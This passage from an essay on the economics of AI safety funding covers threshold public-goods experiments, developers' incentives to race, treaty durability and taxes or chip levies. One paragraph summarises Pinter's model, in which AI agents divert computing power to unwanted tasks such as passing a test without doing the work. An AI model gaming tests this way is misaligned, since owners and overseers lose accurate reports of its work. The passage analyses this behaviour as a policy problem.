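The groups in the bottom row had the least success, but they were right not to pay, since half their savings was too high a price for removing a 10% risk. The failures in the top row are more worrying, because half the groups missed a target that every member would have gained from reaching, most of them narrowly. If the other five players each pay €20, a player who holds back €2 cuts his own expected savings from €20 to about €2, so he has good reason to pay. But if he expects the others to fall short, he has no reason to pay, because his money would be wasted.

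Countries also differ in wealth, unlike these players. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90% version and added games in which players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorer players contributed a disproportionate share.

In these games everyone knew the target. The economist Scott Barrett argues that a climate treaty can hold without outside enforcement when countries know where a catastrophic threshold lies and gain enough by avoiding it. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty about the threshold was small and fail when it was large, and their laboratory results strongly supported this.

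A variation on Milinski's game shows why. Suppose missing the target means certain loss, and each player has €20 left to lose. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere within a €10 range, holding back €1 raises the chance of missing it by 10 percentage points. That costs the player €2 on average, so the player does better to pay. If the range is €40, holding back €1 costs the player an average of only 50 cents, so the player does better to keep the money, even though the six players together lose an average of €3.

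The range of possible costs is much wider for AI safety. Nobody knows how much research would be enough, and the earlier calculation allowed for anything from $100 million to $1 trillion.

The experiments are good evidence that groups can fail to raise money even when all their members would benefit, but poor evidence about a 1% risk of extinction. The students risked only €40, and the lowest risk they faced was 10%. At a 1% risk, each student would have had reason to pay at most 40 cents. Governments, unlike the students, can also collect taxes and punish countries that break an agreement.

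### How much of the harm a developer bears

A company that risks a catastrophe would bear little of the loss. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could release a model early, with a 0.1% risk of killing everyone in the United States. At $10 million a life, the expected loss to Americans is $3.4 trillion. The shareholders can lose no more than the value of the company, so their expected loss is $1 billion, and an early release that earned $2 billion would look profitable to them. The company's staff would die too, but counting 5,000 employees at the same value per life adds only $50 million to the company's expected loss.

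Having several developers makes this worse because, as Shulman and Thornley point out, the one that least appreciates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. If each of five companies has an independent 20% chance of judging an unsafe release to be safe, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them releases.

Companies have commercial reasons to prevent smaller accidents. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies answering customers' questions. When the language model gives bad advice, the agencies pay for the damage. The agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, while the provider may invest too little because its fees don't capture the full value of a safer model. In this analysis, minimum safety standards raise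 investment, although strict ones might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. But Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks, where the victims include people who never bought anything from the company.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models a loss that falls on everyone. Companies give computing power to AI agents, which may divert some of it to a task the owner doesn't want, such as passing a test without doing the work. More diversion raises the chance of an event that destroys part of the economy's output. Prices limit diversion somewhat. As diversion leaves less useful AI work, companies want fewer workers, wages fall, and the remaining AI work becomes more profitable. Since the agents' objective includes profit, they divert less than they otherwise would.

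Each investor ignores how its own computing power affects the shared risk. In Pinter's model of a one-industry economy, companies may therefore buy too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would make people better off. Pinter asked language models for plausible inputs and got a fairly mild result, with little diversion. This is weak evidence because nobody has measured the inputs and Pinter's economic model assumes that an economy survives the loss.

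### Racing for a commercial prize

Competition gives developers another reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three labs into the takeoff model described earlier. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, so each lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. A lab that finishes sooner is also more likely to win a commercial prize, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

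Gan compares this race with a shared rule that maximises the labs' combined value. Under that rule, the labs would accept another month of delay if it lowered the cumulative danger by 0.0025. A racing lab would need a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, and most of the difference comes from the prize.

| Situation in Gan's model | Length of the takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
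| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but each must put 25% of its computing power into safety | About 16 months | 54% |
| A common rule allows up to 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule allows any delay | 69 months | 6% |

A lab that slowed down alone would achieve much less than a rule for all labs, because its rivals would only partly match its slowdown. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. The audits could still reduce risk by making the labs do more safety work, but in the model they don't slow the race.

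The figures are much less reliable than the direction of the effect. Gan chose the strength of the competition so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research, so the model can't show how much the prize matters in practice. It also leaves out money earned from customers during the takeoff period. Under the 25% safety requirement, the labs put the other 75% into capability research and serve no customers, which a real company could hardly afford. The 69-month rule is close to a ban on capability research, since it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for it.

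### Agreements between countries

A rule that binds only American labs would leave foreign labs free to continue. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress from methods that spread from the leader. If the leader pauses, the follower has less left to copy as it closes the gap, so it takes 12 months to catch up. The leader can therefore pause alone for up to a year without falling behind.

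If both countries pause, both face less danger and neither loses ground. Either might still cheat by advancing in secret, so the agreement holds only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. Cheating becomes harder to deter over time because both countries keep adding computing power, which could let a secret programme move faster. After two years, the country that is behind could catch up in less than six months. In Gan's example, the agreement can last about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 32 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

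These numbers rest on assumptions about what each country wants, and they don't predict how long a real treaty would last. But they suggest that developing cheaper ways to count chips and inspect data centres could be a good use of public money, since an agreement may depend on them.

### Ways to raise the money

General taxation could raise the most money. One percent of US GDP is about $1,000 per person. Federal revenue is now roughly 17% of GDP, so it would have to rise by about 6% to cover this. The people who benefit would pay, and the money wouldn't disappear if AI companies' shares fell. But taxes discourage some work and investment. If each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, the total cost of Shulman and Thornley's package is $500 billion, which is still less than its benefit.

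Public spending doesn't change the companies' incentives, and they may respond to safer technology by moving faster. In Gan's model of the race, making safety research 25% more productive would lower the risk from 75% to 63% if the companies kept to their original pace. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 66%.

A levy on AI chips would raise money and make rapid development more expensive. Gan notes that Jones ends his paper on AI spending by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models, should fund safety research. If companies buy $400 billion of these chips a year, a 10% levy would raise at most $40 billion, which is probably as much as people working on AI safety could usefully spend in the next few years. Raising $330 billion would take a levy of more than 80% even if companies kept buying as many chips, and they would surely buy fewer or put them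 in other countries.

The levy would also fall on harmless uses of AI and on safety research. In Pinter's two-industry example, a small charge on AI capacity makes people better off in one industry and worse off in the other, because it also changes prices and investment elsewhere. His results give more support to spending the money on verification, which in his model means paying to make agents less inclined to divert computing power. More verification alone doesn't always help, but a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can.

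A government could instead require each company to use a minimum share of its computing power for safety, which would need little public money. Applying the rule to every company would avoid putting careful ones at a disadvantage, but companies could still relabel other work as safety. The rule also wouldn't fund independent inspectors unless companies handed over some of the money or chips.

Liability would make companies pay for the harm they cause, which would give them a reason to prevent it. It works best for accidents whose victims the company can afford to compensate. After an extinction, no courts or claimants would remain, and even a much smaller catastrophe could cost more than the company is worth. Governments can require insurance, as the United States has done for nuclear power plants since 1957, but no insurer could cover a loss of $3,400 trillion.

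In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company took a risk of uninsurable harm. If one such accident in a million would have killed every American, the extra damages should be $3.4 billion per accident, which a large developer could pay, but at one in 1,000 they would be $3.4 trillion, probably more than it could pay. A court would also need an estimate of that probability, so liability still requires forecasting.

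Even perfect liability might not stop labs from racing. In one of Gan's calculations, the risk falls from 75% to 33% when each lab takes into account all the danger its own research poses to the industry but still competes for the prize. Under the common rule, the risk is 6%.

A chip levy combined with a required safety share looks practical for a budget of a few tens of billions of dollars. A budget of 1% of GDP would have to come mostly from general taxation, which voters would have to accept.

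### What would the public pay?

Pollsters have mostly asked whether AI risk is important, and it is easier to agree with that than with a tax. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 American voters whether they agreed that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% agreed. When a student association asked 273 Harvard undergraduates about the same statement in 2024, about 40% agreed. The statement includes neither a price nor a reduction in risk, so someone who would pay $5 a year and someone who would pay $1,000 could both agree with it.

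Agreement may not turn into political pressure either. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A government might raise money more easily by talking about jobs, but voters would then expect it to spend the money on jobs.

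A survey meant to help set a budget would have to state how much each person would pay and how much the risk would fall. One question might be: "Would you pay $1,000 more in tax each year for ten years to reduce the chance that AI kills everyone in that time from 1% to 0.5%?" Someone who values small risks at the usual $10 million per life should say yes, because the reduction is worth $50,000 to them and costs them $10,000.

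Surveys of what people would pay to reduce the risk would still need careful interpretation, because people often respond to the cause and hardly notice the quantity. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people would pay about the same to remove a 0.1% risk of extinction as a 1% risk, a survey could show that they want a programme but not how large it should be.
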